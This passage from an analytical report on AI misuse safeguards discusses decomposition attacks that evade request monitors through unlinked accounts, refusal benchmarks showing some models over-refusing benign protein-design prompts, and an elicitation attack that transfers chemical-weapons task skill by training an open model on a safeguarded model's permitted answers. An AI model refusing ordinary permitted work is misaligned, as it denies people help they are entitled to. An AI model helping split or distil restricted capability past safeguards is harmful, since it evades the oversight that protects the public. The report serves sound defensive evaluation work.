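| Sun and colleagues, *TwinGate* | Prompts | All traffic, without accounts | General instructions and harmless tasks split into steps |

None of these teams built its test around matched benign requests. A monitor that recognises the pieces of an attack can do well against unrelated traffic but fail when honest users request the same pieces.

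### Two identical records with different outcomes

The decomposition study by Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, examines this harder case. It distinguishes requests that the service can link from requests whose answers reach the same person. The harm depends on who receives the answers, which the service cannot observe.

Suppose three accounts ask the restaurant's assistant about flour, butter and wine respectively. They could belong to three diners with different dietary needs, or to one customer who combines the answers in a notebook. The wording, order, timing and account details are the same in both cases. A monitor that reads only this record must therefore make the same decisions in both, given the same random draws if it uses chance. If it allows all three answers, the recipe gets out only in the case of the single customer.

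The proof also covers anything the service calculates from the record, including embeddings, suspicion scores and the model's own draft answers. These are identical in both situations, so even a more capable monitor can't use them to tell the situations apart. The theorem doesn't rule out clues in real records. Accounts run by one person may share habits or payment details, and a monitor can use such clues where they exist.

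A monitor can still protect the recipe by blocking some of the answers. As the previous section explained, the cheapest way is to block the part of each task that has the fewest matched benign requests. Let *D* be the sum of these smallest numbers over all tasks, and suppose that the misuser tries only once for each part. If the monitor wrongly blocks *B* matched requests on average, then even the best possible monitor can't reduce the attack success rate, measured on the task where the misuser does best, below

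max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

For the study's 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests, *D* is 1,998. If the monitor blocks 1% of the matched requests, *B* is about 114 and attack success is still about 94%, however well the monitor interprets the requests.

### Why familiar users make a defence possible

The calculation changes if the service can recognise its honest users. Suppose a hospital kitchen asks about flour in sauces every day from the same account, while a misuser asks from a new one. The assistant could refuse the first such question from any unfamiliar account, which would stop the misuser and wrongly refuse the hospital only once.

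Sun and colleagues tested this arrangement by assigning all the matched benign requests for each part to one stable, recognisable group. Refusing the first request from a new group for one necessary part of each task stopped all 91 tasks and wrongly blocked about 0.80% of matched requests, or one per task. When every honest user instead arrived through a new group, the share wrongly blocked returned to the previous section's 17.54%, because having a new account no longer distinguished attackers from honest users.

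Real services probably fall between these extremes. In one set of simulations, which grouped honest users at random many times and allowed the monitor to block 1% of matched requests, the median attack success rate was about 80%, and most results were between 36% and 91%. Public data doesn't show how honest requests are grouped in practice, so people outside a developer can't tell which figure is closest to its service.

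The result also assumes that a misuser tries each part only once. Each further attempt is another chance to get an answer. The service can't tell from a block whether it stopped a misuser or an honest user. If it limits wrongful blocks to a fixed low rate, the theory predicts that the probability of a successful attack approaches 1 as attempts increase.

### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues next tested whether practical monitors come close to the theoretical limits. They compared ten policies: no defence, eight practical monitors, and one with privileged information about which part each request supplied. A policy could wrongly block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They set the thresholds on one group of tasks and measured the results on another, with one attempt per part.

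| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.61% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Guard model on the current request | 100% | 0% | 0.498% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters checked by a language model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary plus the current request | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.135% |
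| Language model with descriptions of known tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Record of capabilities, judged by a language model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching to known parts, with a record of those supplied | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Privileged map of requests to parts, one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

No policy protected effectively while keeping wrongful blocking within both limits. The running summary stopped 2.36% of attacks, and the other policies within the limits stopped none. Three others stopped about 6% but exceeded the limit on matched requests. The privileged map stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. When the researchers gave the map a separate record for each account, it stopped no attacks, because no single account collected enough parts.

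TwinGate performed very differently than in its original paper. At settings that kept within the limit on matched requests alone, it blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. The cluster-based policy, adapted from Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor, also stopped no attacks, although the original monitor had caught about two-thirds of attacks in a large stream of unrelated traffic.

No policy within the limits reliably blocked a misuser's requests more often than honest users' requests for the same thing. Poor recognition was not the main reason, since five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for parts of a task from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.969 to 0.989.

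The policies also did poorly on a separate set of unfamiliar tasks. The policies within both limits left attack success at 99% or higher. The running summary reduced it to 2.54%, but only by blocking 64.73% of matched requests.

The test is deliberately difficult for the monitors. All the tasks are synthetic programming problems, models wrote the matched requests, and the misuser has accounts that the service can't link. Sun and colleagues also restricted some monitors to reading requests, although the original designs could use answers or tool activity. An agent working through a long attack may leave more evidence than a series of short questions. The results are therefore strong evidence of a weakness, but they don't estimate how often real monitors fail.

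### Evidence from outside the record

For comparison, Sun and colleagues included a monitor that was given the recipient of each answer. It stopped every task without blocking any honest request. A service can't observe the recipients directly, but it can collect evidence that the requests don't contain, or limit what users can combine.

Identity checks help link accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment methods, device details and login credentials as signals, since these are harder to vary between accounts than a user ID. Checks that make new accounts harder to open also limit repeated attempts. Authorisation, including verified-access programmes, instead restricts some capabilities to people or organisations with an established need for them.

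A developer can also control how people use a model's outputs, for example by running code in a restricted environment or limiting which tools an agent can operate. The user gets a result without everything needed to do something else. This protects the withheld details but doesn't help someone who wants to learn how to produce the result themselves.

These measures have gaps. Someone can borrow a verified account, and a developer's records don't show what a user obtained from another company's model. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures reduce access and privacy. People who can't prove their identity, or have good reason not to reveal it, may lose access to legitimate help.

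Monitoring intrudes on privacy. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". To connect a request with one made months earlier, a developer has to keep records on every user, since it can't know in advance who will misuse the model. A store of the most suspicious prompts may contain an honest user's questions about an illness or unpublished research. Comparing accounts intrudes further, because a stranger's requests can make that user's conversation look like part of an attack.

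Deleting records sooner would reduce the exposure, but it would let a patient misuser wait until their earlier requests had been deleted. A developer could instead keep only a checklist like Magnet's and delete the conversations. That would reveal less about each user, but a person wrongly flagged would have no transcript to show what they had asked.

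## Measuring refusals and the usefulness of answers

Most published scores for safeguards are refusal rates. To judge how much restricted help a model gives, an evaluator needs to measure both which requests the model refuses and how much its answers to the rest would help someone.

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of hazardous requests, and a share *u* of its answers to the others would work in practice. The share of hazardous requests that produce working help is then

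(1 − *r*) × *u*

A weak model that refuses 20% of requests and gets 10% of its answers right gives 8 usable answers per 100 requests. A stronger model that refuses 80% and gets 90% of its answers right gives 18, more than twice as many, even though it refuses four times as often.

### Two kinds of mistake in one rate

A refusal rate can mislead even an evaluator who cares only about refusals, because it combines correct refusals with over-refusals. For example, if a test has equal numbers of hazardous and benign prompts, a model that refuses all the hazardous prompts and none of the benign ones has the same refusal rate as a model that does the reverse.

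| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous prompts refused | 90% | 70% |
| Benign prompts refused | 60% | 5% |
| All prompts refused | 75% | 37.5% |
| Youden's *J* | 0.30 | 0.65 |

By refusal rate, A looks twice as cautious as B. But A refuses most of the benign prompts too, so a refusal from A says little about whether the request was dangerous. Youden's *J*, a statistic from diagnostic medicine, measures how well a model distinguishes the two groups:

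*J* = share of hazardous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything, refuses nothing, or refuses at random scores 0. A negative score means the model refuses benign prompts more often than hazardous ones.

A higher *J* doesn't automatically make B the better choice, because *J* weights both error rates equally. For every 100 prompts of each kind, A stops 20 more hazardous requests than B and wrongly refuses 55 more benign ones, or 2.75 for each extra hazardous request it stops. A developer that fears severe harm might accept that ratio, but it is far higher on real traffic. If only 100 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful, as in the earlier classifier example, A would wrongly refuse about 27,500 more legitimate requests than B for each extra harmful one it stopped. Evaluators should therefore report both rates along with *J*,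 so readers can apply their own weights.

### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used *J* to compare 19 models in May 2026. Its motivation was practical, since researchers increasingly use language models to run protein-design software, and a single refusal can stop a whole sequence of steps.

The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 matched sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work on different proteins, which the team chose from public databases using fixed rules. The benign prompt concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline prompt concerns one from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use prompt concerns a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Because the task stays the same, a difference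 in refusals within a set should come mainly from the protein.

The team ran each prompt five times on each model, with the same short, neutral instruction about the assistant's role. Three judge models sorted each response into one of five categories: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal, or no usable response. In this benchmark, *J* is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts, excluding borderline prompts. The paper defines refusal inconsistently, but its published rates match the sum of direct and indirect refusals.

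The table shows eight of the 19 models.

| Model | All prompts refused | Rank by refusal rate | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* | Rank by *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 1 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 2 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 3 (tied) | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 5 | 32.3% | 100% | 0.677 | 2 |
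| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 6 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 7 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 8 | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 10 | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 8 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every prompt, the highest rate in the panel, so it had one of the lower values of *J*. The least restrictive model refused only 0.1% of prompts, so its *J* was also close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused less than half of the prompts but distinguished the two groups best.

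The two Opus models show how a refusal rate can make a worse safeguard look better. Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use prompts, so Opus 4.7 couldn't refuse more of them. The overall refusal rate rose by about 16 percentage points, while *J* fell by almost two-thirds.

### Which prompts a model ought to refuse

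*J* also depends on the assumption that a model should refuse the prompts in the hazardous group. RefusalBench's dual-use prompts include a legitimate research context, so some refusals it counts as correct would turn away a scientist with a good reason to ask. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated a second version of *J*, replacing the dual-use prompts with 15 that openly ask for help with a harmful aim and give no legitimate purpose.

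This changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.132 to 0.922 because it refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts while answering most of the dual-use ones. GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused only 10.7% of the openly harmful prompts. Grok 4.20 stays first, with 0.970.

Weidener and colleagues prefer the original version because telling matched prompts apart is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. But a developer that chooses to support legitimate pathogen research would expect a low score on that version. Gemini's low score may reflect a permissive policy more than an inability to recognise danger. A permissive policy on research can't explain why three models refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful prompts.

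The scores also describe a whole product in a particular configuration. The Claude models gave the same policy-based reason in 99.8% of their refusals, which suggests that a filter around the model produced many of them. When the team tried four other instructions on 36 of the prompts, refusal rates for two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but Amazon Nova Pro's rose from zero to 86.7% when the instruction told it to refuse if in doubt.

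### Partial answers

A response can fall between a refusal and a full answer. On the dual-use prompts, the share of partial answers ranged from 0% for all four Claude models to 64.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. DeepSeek R1 refused none of these prompts but answered 36.2% of them only partially. Nine of the 18 models that the team classed as frontier refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to at least a tenth.

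The judges recorded a safety-related reason for only 32.4% of the nine models' 540 partial answers, so there is limited evidence that these answers reflect caution. In the others, a model may have left things out because it didn't know them.

Weidener and colleagues didn't grade how useful the partial answers were. An answer containing a complete method and a warning would receive the same label as one containing only harmless background. The 64.3% figure therefore doesn't show how much Gemini's partial answers revealed.

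### BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, addresses more directly what a model should answer. It contains 542 prompts that 15 specialists wrote by hand and experts reviewed in three rounds. The prompts fall into three sets, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Intended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse all general users |
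| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Refuse general users, but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

Many prompts in the last set are close to the boundary. They ask for harmless, general or widely known information about subjects that sound risky, and the specialists decided in advance that a model should answer them. The prompts also vary in tone, length and directness, so a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

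Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, running each prompt ten times per model. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the restricted prompts, and most answered more than 98% of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of restricted prompts but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones, and its wrongful refusals were concentrated near the boundary.

Averages can also hide a gap in one subject. One theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Marshall and colleagues withheld its name. A developer that saw only an overall score above 94% would have no reason to look for such a gap.

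Scores can also go out of date quickly. On 2 July 2026 the team repeated the test on four models it had first tested a few weeks earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added filtering around the model. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed about the same. The share of benign prompts each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Gemini's increased strictness came with little extra over-refusal on this test.

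### Beam's results

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies BioTIER to Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Beam refused 62.9% of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, or 64.6% of the two sets together. It answered 97.2% of the benign prompts as expected, which gives it a *J* of about 0.62.

The company ran the same test on 12 other open models: Muse Glimmer, GPT-OSS-120B, Inkling 1T, Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Muse Glimmer refused the largest share of restricted prompts, at 77.1%. Beam came second and GPT-OSS-120B third, at 61.3%. None of the others refused more than 35.9%. On the benign prompts, Beam scored lowest, at 97.2%, while the other models scored between 97.7% and 100%. The gap between Beam and the next-lowest score is less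 than one prompt out of 144.

Beam is therefore stricter than most open models, with little measured loss of usefulness. However, it still answered more than a third of the prompts that BioTIER's policy would deny to every general user. It refused these prompts slightly less often than the dual-use prompts, which the policy allows verified researchers to ask. The scores apply only to Beam as released, before anyone retrains it.

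Reflection AI tested Beam's knowledge separately. On 100 questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam got 61% right, the highest score of the 13 models, though four others were within a point. SecureBio, which supplied the expert benchmark, reports that 31% is above the median for specialists answering questions in their own fields. A refusal score of 64.6% would mean something different for a model that knew very little biology, because its answers would be less useful.

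### When two benchmarks disagree

Several models appear in both RefusalBench and BioTIER, and some of their results are very different.

| Model | Measure | RefusalBench | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benign prompts refused | 57.9% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Benign prompts refused | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Dual-use or restricted prompts refused | 95.3% | Under 30% |

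The choice of benign prompts probably explains much of the difference for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. RefusalBench's benign prompts ask for detailed design work, while BioTIER's are generally shorter and more conceptual than its restricted prompts. A model that refuses all detailed, practical requests can therefore do fairly well on BioTIER, but its refusals of benign requests would show up in RefusalBench's matched sets.

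RefusalBench ranked Kimi K2.6 as the strictest model, but two other teams found it permissive. One of them, Reflection AI, found that it refused at most 35.9% of BioTIER's restricted prompts. The tests used different prompts, but the outside service through which Weidener and colleagues reached the model may also have added its own filter. Until someone tests that, Kimi's first place in the RefusalBench ranking is weak evidence about the model itself.

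Even the same prompts can give different scores. GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% of BioTIER's restricted prompts in SecureBio's test and 61.3% in Reflection AI's, although its published weights hadn't changed. The teams used different judge models, and one of Reflection AI's three judges was GPT-OSS-120B itself. They may also have run the model with different settings. This 14-point gap is a good reason not to compare scores from different reports too closely.

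### A perfect score with a leak

Suppose an evaluator tests the restaurant's cooking assistant with 100 requests for the house sauce and 100 ordinary cooking questions. The assistant refuses every sauce request and answers every ordinary question, so *J* = 1. A customer with the old cookbook can still identify the recipe by asking about flour, butter and wine. Each of those answers counts as a success in the test, because the assistant should answer questions about ingredients.

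RefusalBench and BioTIER test one request at a time, so they don't measure what a user could learn by combining several permitted answers. BioTIER's grading also misses some of the information revealed in a single answer, because its judges count a response as a refusal if it replaces the requested material with general or neighbouring information. That rule is sensible for testing whether a model withholds what the user asked for, but an evaluator concerned with neighbouring domains also needs to know how useful the replacement is.

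Marshall and colleagues state that their score doesn't measure uplift. An answer to a restricted prompt counts against a model even if it is incomplete or wrong. The least restrictive model in their study answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, but this alone doesn't show that any of the answers would have helped.

### Grading answers by keywords

Evaluators can't safely carry out a hazardous procedure to see whether it works, so they usually grade the text of the answer. A common method is a keyword rubric. Evaluators collect strong answers to a task, note the technical terms and values that recur in them, and score a new answer by the share of these it contains. Sharma and colleagues used such rubrics in 2025 to test Anthropic's classifiers.

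A rubric for brown sauce might have five keywords: butter, flour, stock, simmer and strain. Two recipes show what it can miss.

| Recipe | Keywords matched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tips dry flour straight into boiling stock, then adds butter, simmers and strains | 5 of 5 | Lumps |
| Thickens simmering stock with arrowroot mixed in cold water, then adds butter | 3 of 5 | A smooth sauce |

A rubric can give full marks to a recipe that fails, because it uses all the right words, and deduct marks from one that works because it uses a different method. The same problem can inflate the measured risk of a model. Language models can describe a procedure fluently without getting every step right, and a single wrong solvent or a step in the wrong order can ruin the result. A rubric might award 90% to an answer that gets nine of ten steps right, even if the error in the tenth makes the whole procedure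 fail.

A wrong answer can still be useful, because an expert might correct the mistake and a novice might ask again. How much a flawed procedure helps depends on the reader, which is another reason not to treat a text score as a direct measure of uplift.

### Comparing answers with an anchor

Kaunismaa and colleagues needed a better measure for their study, since a model trained on another's answers might pick up its teacher's vocabulary without its accuracy. They used eight chemical-weapons tasks from Sharma and colleagues' work and developed a method called anchored comparison, which has four steps:

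1. Strong models write several reference answers, or anchors, for each task.
2. A language model identifies three or four important subgoals that every anchor covers.
3. A grader, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the tested answer and an anchor on each subgoal, looking at technical accuracy, detail and whether the steps make sense together.
4. The evaluators average the differences over all subgoals and anchors to get a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means that the answer is as good as the anchors.

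For a sauce, the subgoals might be thickening it, building its flavour and getting the consistency right. A grader with some knowledge of cooking would give the dry flour a low score for thickening and accept the arrowroot. The anchors only provide a fixed point for comparison, so they don't have to be perfect.

The team checked both methods in three ways.

| Test | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric |
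|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on which of two answers was better | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Score for expert-checked procedures | 4.6 out of 8 | About 40% of keywords |
| Score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks | 2.6 out of 8 | 82% of keywords |
| Score for Llama 3.3 70B on the same tasks | 0.8 out of 8 | About 40% of keywords |

For the agreement test, chemical-weapons specialists compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and judged which answer in each pair was more likely to work. The rubric agreed with them 75% of the time, while picking the longer answer agreed 72% of the time, a difference of about four pairs. On this test, the rubric's count of technical terms was therefore hardly more informative than the length of the answer.

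To test whether the rubric caught mistakes, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert realistic errors into good answers, such as a changed temperature or reordered steps. The rubric rarely penalised these errors because most of them left its keywords in place.

The expert-checked procedures came from a chemistry journal and described how to make ordinary compounds. They scored no higher on the rubric than answers from Llama, a much weaker model than Claude, and far below Claude's own answers. The rubric's keywords came from frontier models' answers, so answers written like those scored higher. The rubric could therefore overstate the danger of a fluent imitation and understate that of a correct method described in unusual terms.

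Anchored comparison ranked the three sources in the expected order, but it tends to give longer answers higher scores because its grader treats them as more detailed. Kaunismaa and colleagues controlled for this in nearly all their experiments by asking models for answers of a similar length and discarding those that were far too long or short. Otherwise, training that only made a model's answers longer could have looked like a gain in skill.

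### What a language-model grader leaves uncertain

Anchored comparison is clearly better than the rubric, but it still missed nearly half of the planted mistakes. Another language model wrote those mistakes, and the errors that models make naturally may be easier or harder to find. The grader can also invent faults or merits. Averaging over repeated gradings and several anchors reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the grader consistently gets the chemistry wrong. This becomes more of a problem as the tested models improve, since a grader may fail to identify a correct answer that goes beyond its knowledge.

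The experts provide a limited outside check. They judged which of two answers looked more likely to work, but nobody carried out the procedures. The 88% agreement is about which answer is better, so it doesn't establish that a procedure with a particular score would succeed.

Judging whether a response is a refusal is much easier, and language models usually agree about it. Marshall and colleagues' three judges were unanimous on about 96% of the responses they graded. But judges who agree can share a mistake, and one bad judge can distort a result. When Weidener and colleagues tested other instructions, one of their judges labelled responses unusable 58.1% of the time, including long technical answers. In one condition, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% if responses that the panel labelled unusable were counted as refusals, and 15.0% if they were left out. The researchers found the problem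 because they read some of the responses themselves.

Evaluators can also measure what people manage to do with a model. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for a restricted biological task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

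Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, and it couldn't measure uplift because it had no group working without a model. It also graded written plans, and only a laboratory trial can test whether a novice could carry one out.

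## Capability transfer when a second model is trained on permitted answers

Benchmarks such as BioTIER grade the answers a model gives to the person asking. They don't measure whether a second model can learn to do what the first refuses by training on the first model's permitted answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this and found that an open-weight model trained only on a safeguarded model's permitted answers got better at chemistry tasks that the safeguarded model refuses.

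### The experiment

A safeguarded frontier model has extensive chemistry knowledge but refuses hazardous requests. Some open-weight models answer every request but have too little chemistry knowledge to answer well. In work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues asked whether training could produce a model that has the frontier model's knowledge and answers every request.

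In most of the experiments, four open-weight models learned from answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model then attempted eight restricted chemical-weapons tasks, and a grader scored the attempts by anchored comparison, the method described in the previous section. The researchers screened out training material that looked directly useful for weapons, so any improvement should have come from harmless answers. Better filters for hazardous content would therefore not have prevented the improvement.

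In decomposition, as when Jones and colleagues combined a capable model with a weaker one in 2024, the capable model has to help with each new task. This method needs the safeguarded model only to produce the training data. Afterwards the open-weight model works alone. The safeguarded model's developer never receives a request connected with the restricted task, and closing the account by then would not affect what the open-weight model can do.

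### Performance gap recovered

The paper's main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak and a strong model that training closes:

PGR = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak)

"Weak" is the open-weight model's score before training, "trained" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the score of an unrestricted frontier model. If these are 2.0, 2.8 and 4.0, training closed 0.8 of the 2.0-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. A negative PGR means training made the model worse, and a PGR above 100% means the trained model scored higher than the strong one.

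PGR is a ratio, so it can hide how good the answers are. These invented scores show how:

| Weak | Trained | Strong | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 40% |

The first two models improved by the same amount, but the second has half the PGR because the strong model it is compared with is better. The third has the same PGR as the first, although all of its scores are poor. PGR therefore measures transfer from one model to another, and determining whether the trained model is dangerous requires a separate test.

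### Results for four open models

Kaunismaa and colleagues compared training on Claude's answers with two baselines that used roughly similar amounts of text. In one, the open-weight model trained on its own answers, to test whether the training process alone was enough. In the other, it trained on chemistry textbooks at high-school to undergraduate level, to test whether public information would work as well. The table gives the average PGR over the eight tasks.

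| Open-weight model | Textbooks | Its own answers | Claude's permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1% | 0.8% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −7.1% | 3.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3% | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6% | −1.1% | 38.8% |

All four models improved substantially when trained on Claude's answers, but hardly at all when trained on their own answers or on introductory textbooks. The self-generated baseline is more informative, because it shows that more practice at writing chemistry answers doesn't help unless the examples are better than what the model can already write. The textbook baseline supports a narrower conclusion, because introductory textbooks are only a small part of what is publicly available.

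The paper calls the method an "elicitation attack", which suggests that the training brings out knowledge the open-weight model already has. Larger models scored higher, which fits that explanation because they probably absorbed more chemistry in pretraining. Their scores would also fit the simpler explanation that larger models learn new material better, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to anyone hoping to make open-weight models safer by removing knowledge from them, because removal would work less well if the training can put the knowledge back.

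The keyword rubric would have given Llama 3.3 70B a more alarming PGR of 61.5%, instead of 38.8%. It also showed an 18.0% gain from training that model on its own answers, where anchored comparison showed a slight loss. Some of the improvement measured by the rubric evidently comes from changes in vocabulary.

### A better source model

The team also kept Llama 3.3 70B as the open-weight model and changed which model supplied the answers. Llama improved more with each successive Anthropic or OpenAI release they tested. Answers from Claude 4 Opus, released in 2025, raised Llama's PGR to 71.1%.

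That figure still uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older model, as the strong model. Llama closed 71.1% of its gap with Sonnet, but its gap with Opus would be wider if Opus does better on these tasks. For example, if Llama starts at 2.0, Sonnet scores 4.0 and Opus scores 5.0 (again, invented numbers), a trained score of 3.42 gives a PGR of 71% against Sonnet but only 47% against Opus. A fixed ceiling makes sense for comparing sources over time, because otherwise the standard would rise with each release.

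Results also varied widely across the eight tasks. On one, the trained Llama reached a PGR of about 180%, meaning it scored well above Sonnet itself. If that result comes from the same run as the 71.1% average, the other seven tasks averaged about 56%.

More training data generally helped too, but the gains levelled off early on some tasks and continued up to the largest amount tested on others. Limiting how many answers one customer can collect would therefore reduce the transfer much more on some tasks than on others.

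### How much the safeguards reduced the transfer

Training a model only on answers that safeguards permit should work less well than training it on harmful ones. To measure the difference, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmful chemical-weapons answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, separately, on benign answers from the same model. The harmful answers gave a PGR of 50.9% and the benign ones 33.7%, so using only benign answers removed about a third of the gain.

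The test may understate what blocking achieves. To keep it fair, the researchers removed harmful answers that mentioned the compounds in the eight tasks. Someone with unrestricted access to the source model would have no reason to remove them, and could also ask the model to do the tasks itself.

The quality of the source model mattered more than the restriction to benign answers. Benign answers from Claude 4 Opus gave a PGR about 20 points higher than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the question sets differed, so the gap isn't exact. The result suggests that a developer can keep its safeguards as strict as before and still pass on more of the restricted capability with each new release.

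The team also tried a source with stronger protection, Anthropic's 2025 demonstration system. It refused almost all of the original chemistry questions, so the team used a different set of permitted questions. Training on the system's answers gave a PGR of 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for training on an unguarded model's answers to questions of the original kind.

The classifiers provided essentially no protection on the questions they allowed. The 1.8-point difference doesn't show that they made the transfer worse, because a change of questions alone can shift the result by several points. Two sets of benign questions put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 38.8% and 33.7%. The classifiers worked as their designers intended. They judged whether an answer was harmful to the person reading it, and allowed these answers because they were not.

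### The effect of distance between domains

A developer that wants to prevent the transfer needs to know which permitted subjects contribute to it. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers in each of six benign domains, then tested each trained model on the same restricted tasks. Two domains belonged to the same branch of chemistry as the tasks, two to a neighbouring branch, and two to other sciences.

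| Relation to the restricted tasks | Average PGR in the two domains | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same branch | 33.7% and 28.6% | 3.6 and 4.9 |
| Neighbouring branch | 11.2% and 7.4% | 3.5 and 3.4 |
| Other sciences | 17.7% and 16.9% | 3.5 and 4.1 |

Transfer was clearly strongest within the same branch, but it didn't fall steadily with distance. Training on the other sciences transferred somewhat more than training on the neighbouring branch. Standard errors were three to five points, so this reversal could be partly chance. It could also mean that broad subjects include some material from the relevant branch. Either way, how closely a subject is related to the restricted branch only roughly predicts how much restricted skill a model gains from training on it.

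The comparison helps to rule out the possibility that the open-weight model had only learned to write like Claude. Answers in all six domains were similar in length and format, so if style explained the whole gain, training on any of the domains should have produced about the same improvement. Style, or a general habit of being thorough, could still explain some of the gain, since even the least relevant material gave a PGR of 7% or more, while training on the model's own answers produced no gain.

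### How much a developer would have to restrict

The paper calls these results "somewhat promising for defenders" because they suggest that a developer would need to restrict only the closest domains. For this pair of models, the PGR was 50.9% with harmful answers available. The figures suggest that blocking those answers would reduce it to 33.7%. If the developer also blocked the whole branch, and the next most useful domain took its place, the PGR would still be 17.7%.

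The second step would block a great deal of legitimate use, because the branch is a standard part of a chemistry education and many people use it at work. Blocking only the questions most like the restricted tasks would not be enough. One of the two same-branch domains left out the main skill that the tasks require, and it still gave 28.6%, close enough to 33.7% that the difference may be chance.

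The test of the guarded system also raises doubts about whether a developer could enforce such a restriction. That system already refused nearly every question in one part of the branch, which greatly hindered ordinary chemists, yet the transfer was just as large with other permitted questions. A subject restriction works only if the safeguard detects the relevant knowledge wherever it comes up, which is harder than detecting the name of a subject.

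A less drastic option would be to keep the subject open but give unknown users less detail. Safe-completions already do this for restricted requests. Extending it to permitted requests would make the help worse for everyone in the branch, and the study doesn't show how much detail a developer would have to remove to stop the transfer.

### How far the evidence goes

The improvement appears in four models and clearly exceeds both baselines, so the basic finding is fairly solid, but the danger it poses is harder to judge.

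All eight tasks come from one area of chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other fields, such as biology, where success may depend more on knowing particular facts. If so, training on answers about neighbouring subjects might help less, because a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact from good general practice. Someone would have to test this separately for each field.

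The scores also come from a language-model grader, so the weaknesses described in the previous section apply here too. This experiment adds another weakness, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the reference answers used as anchors, and a model trained on Claude's answers might score higher just by resembling them. The weaker results from training on Claude's answers in distant domains count against this as the main explanation. The human specialists' agreement with the grader is also somewhat reassuring, because the pairs they compared included answers from the trained Llama.

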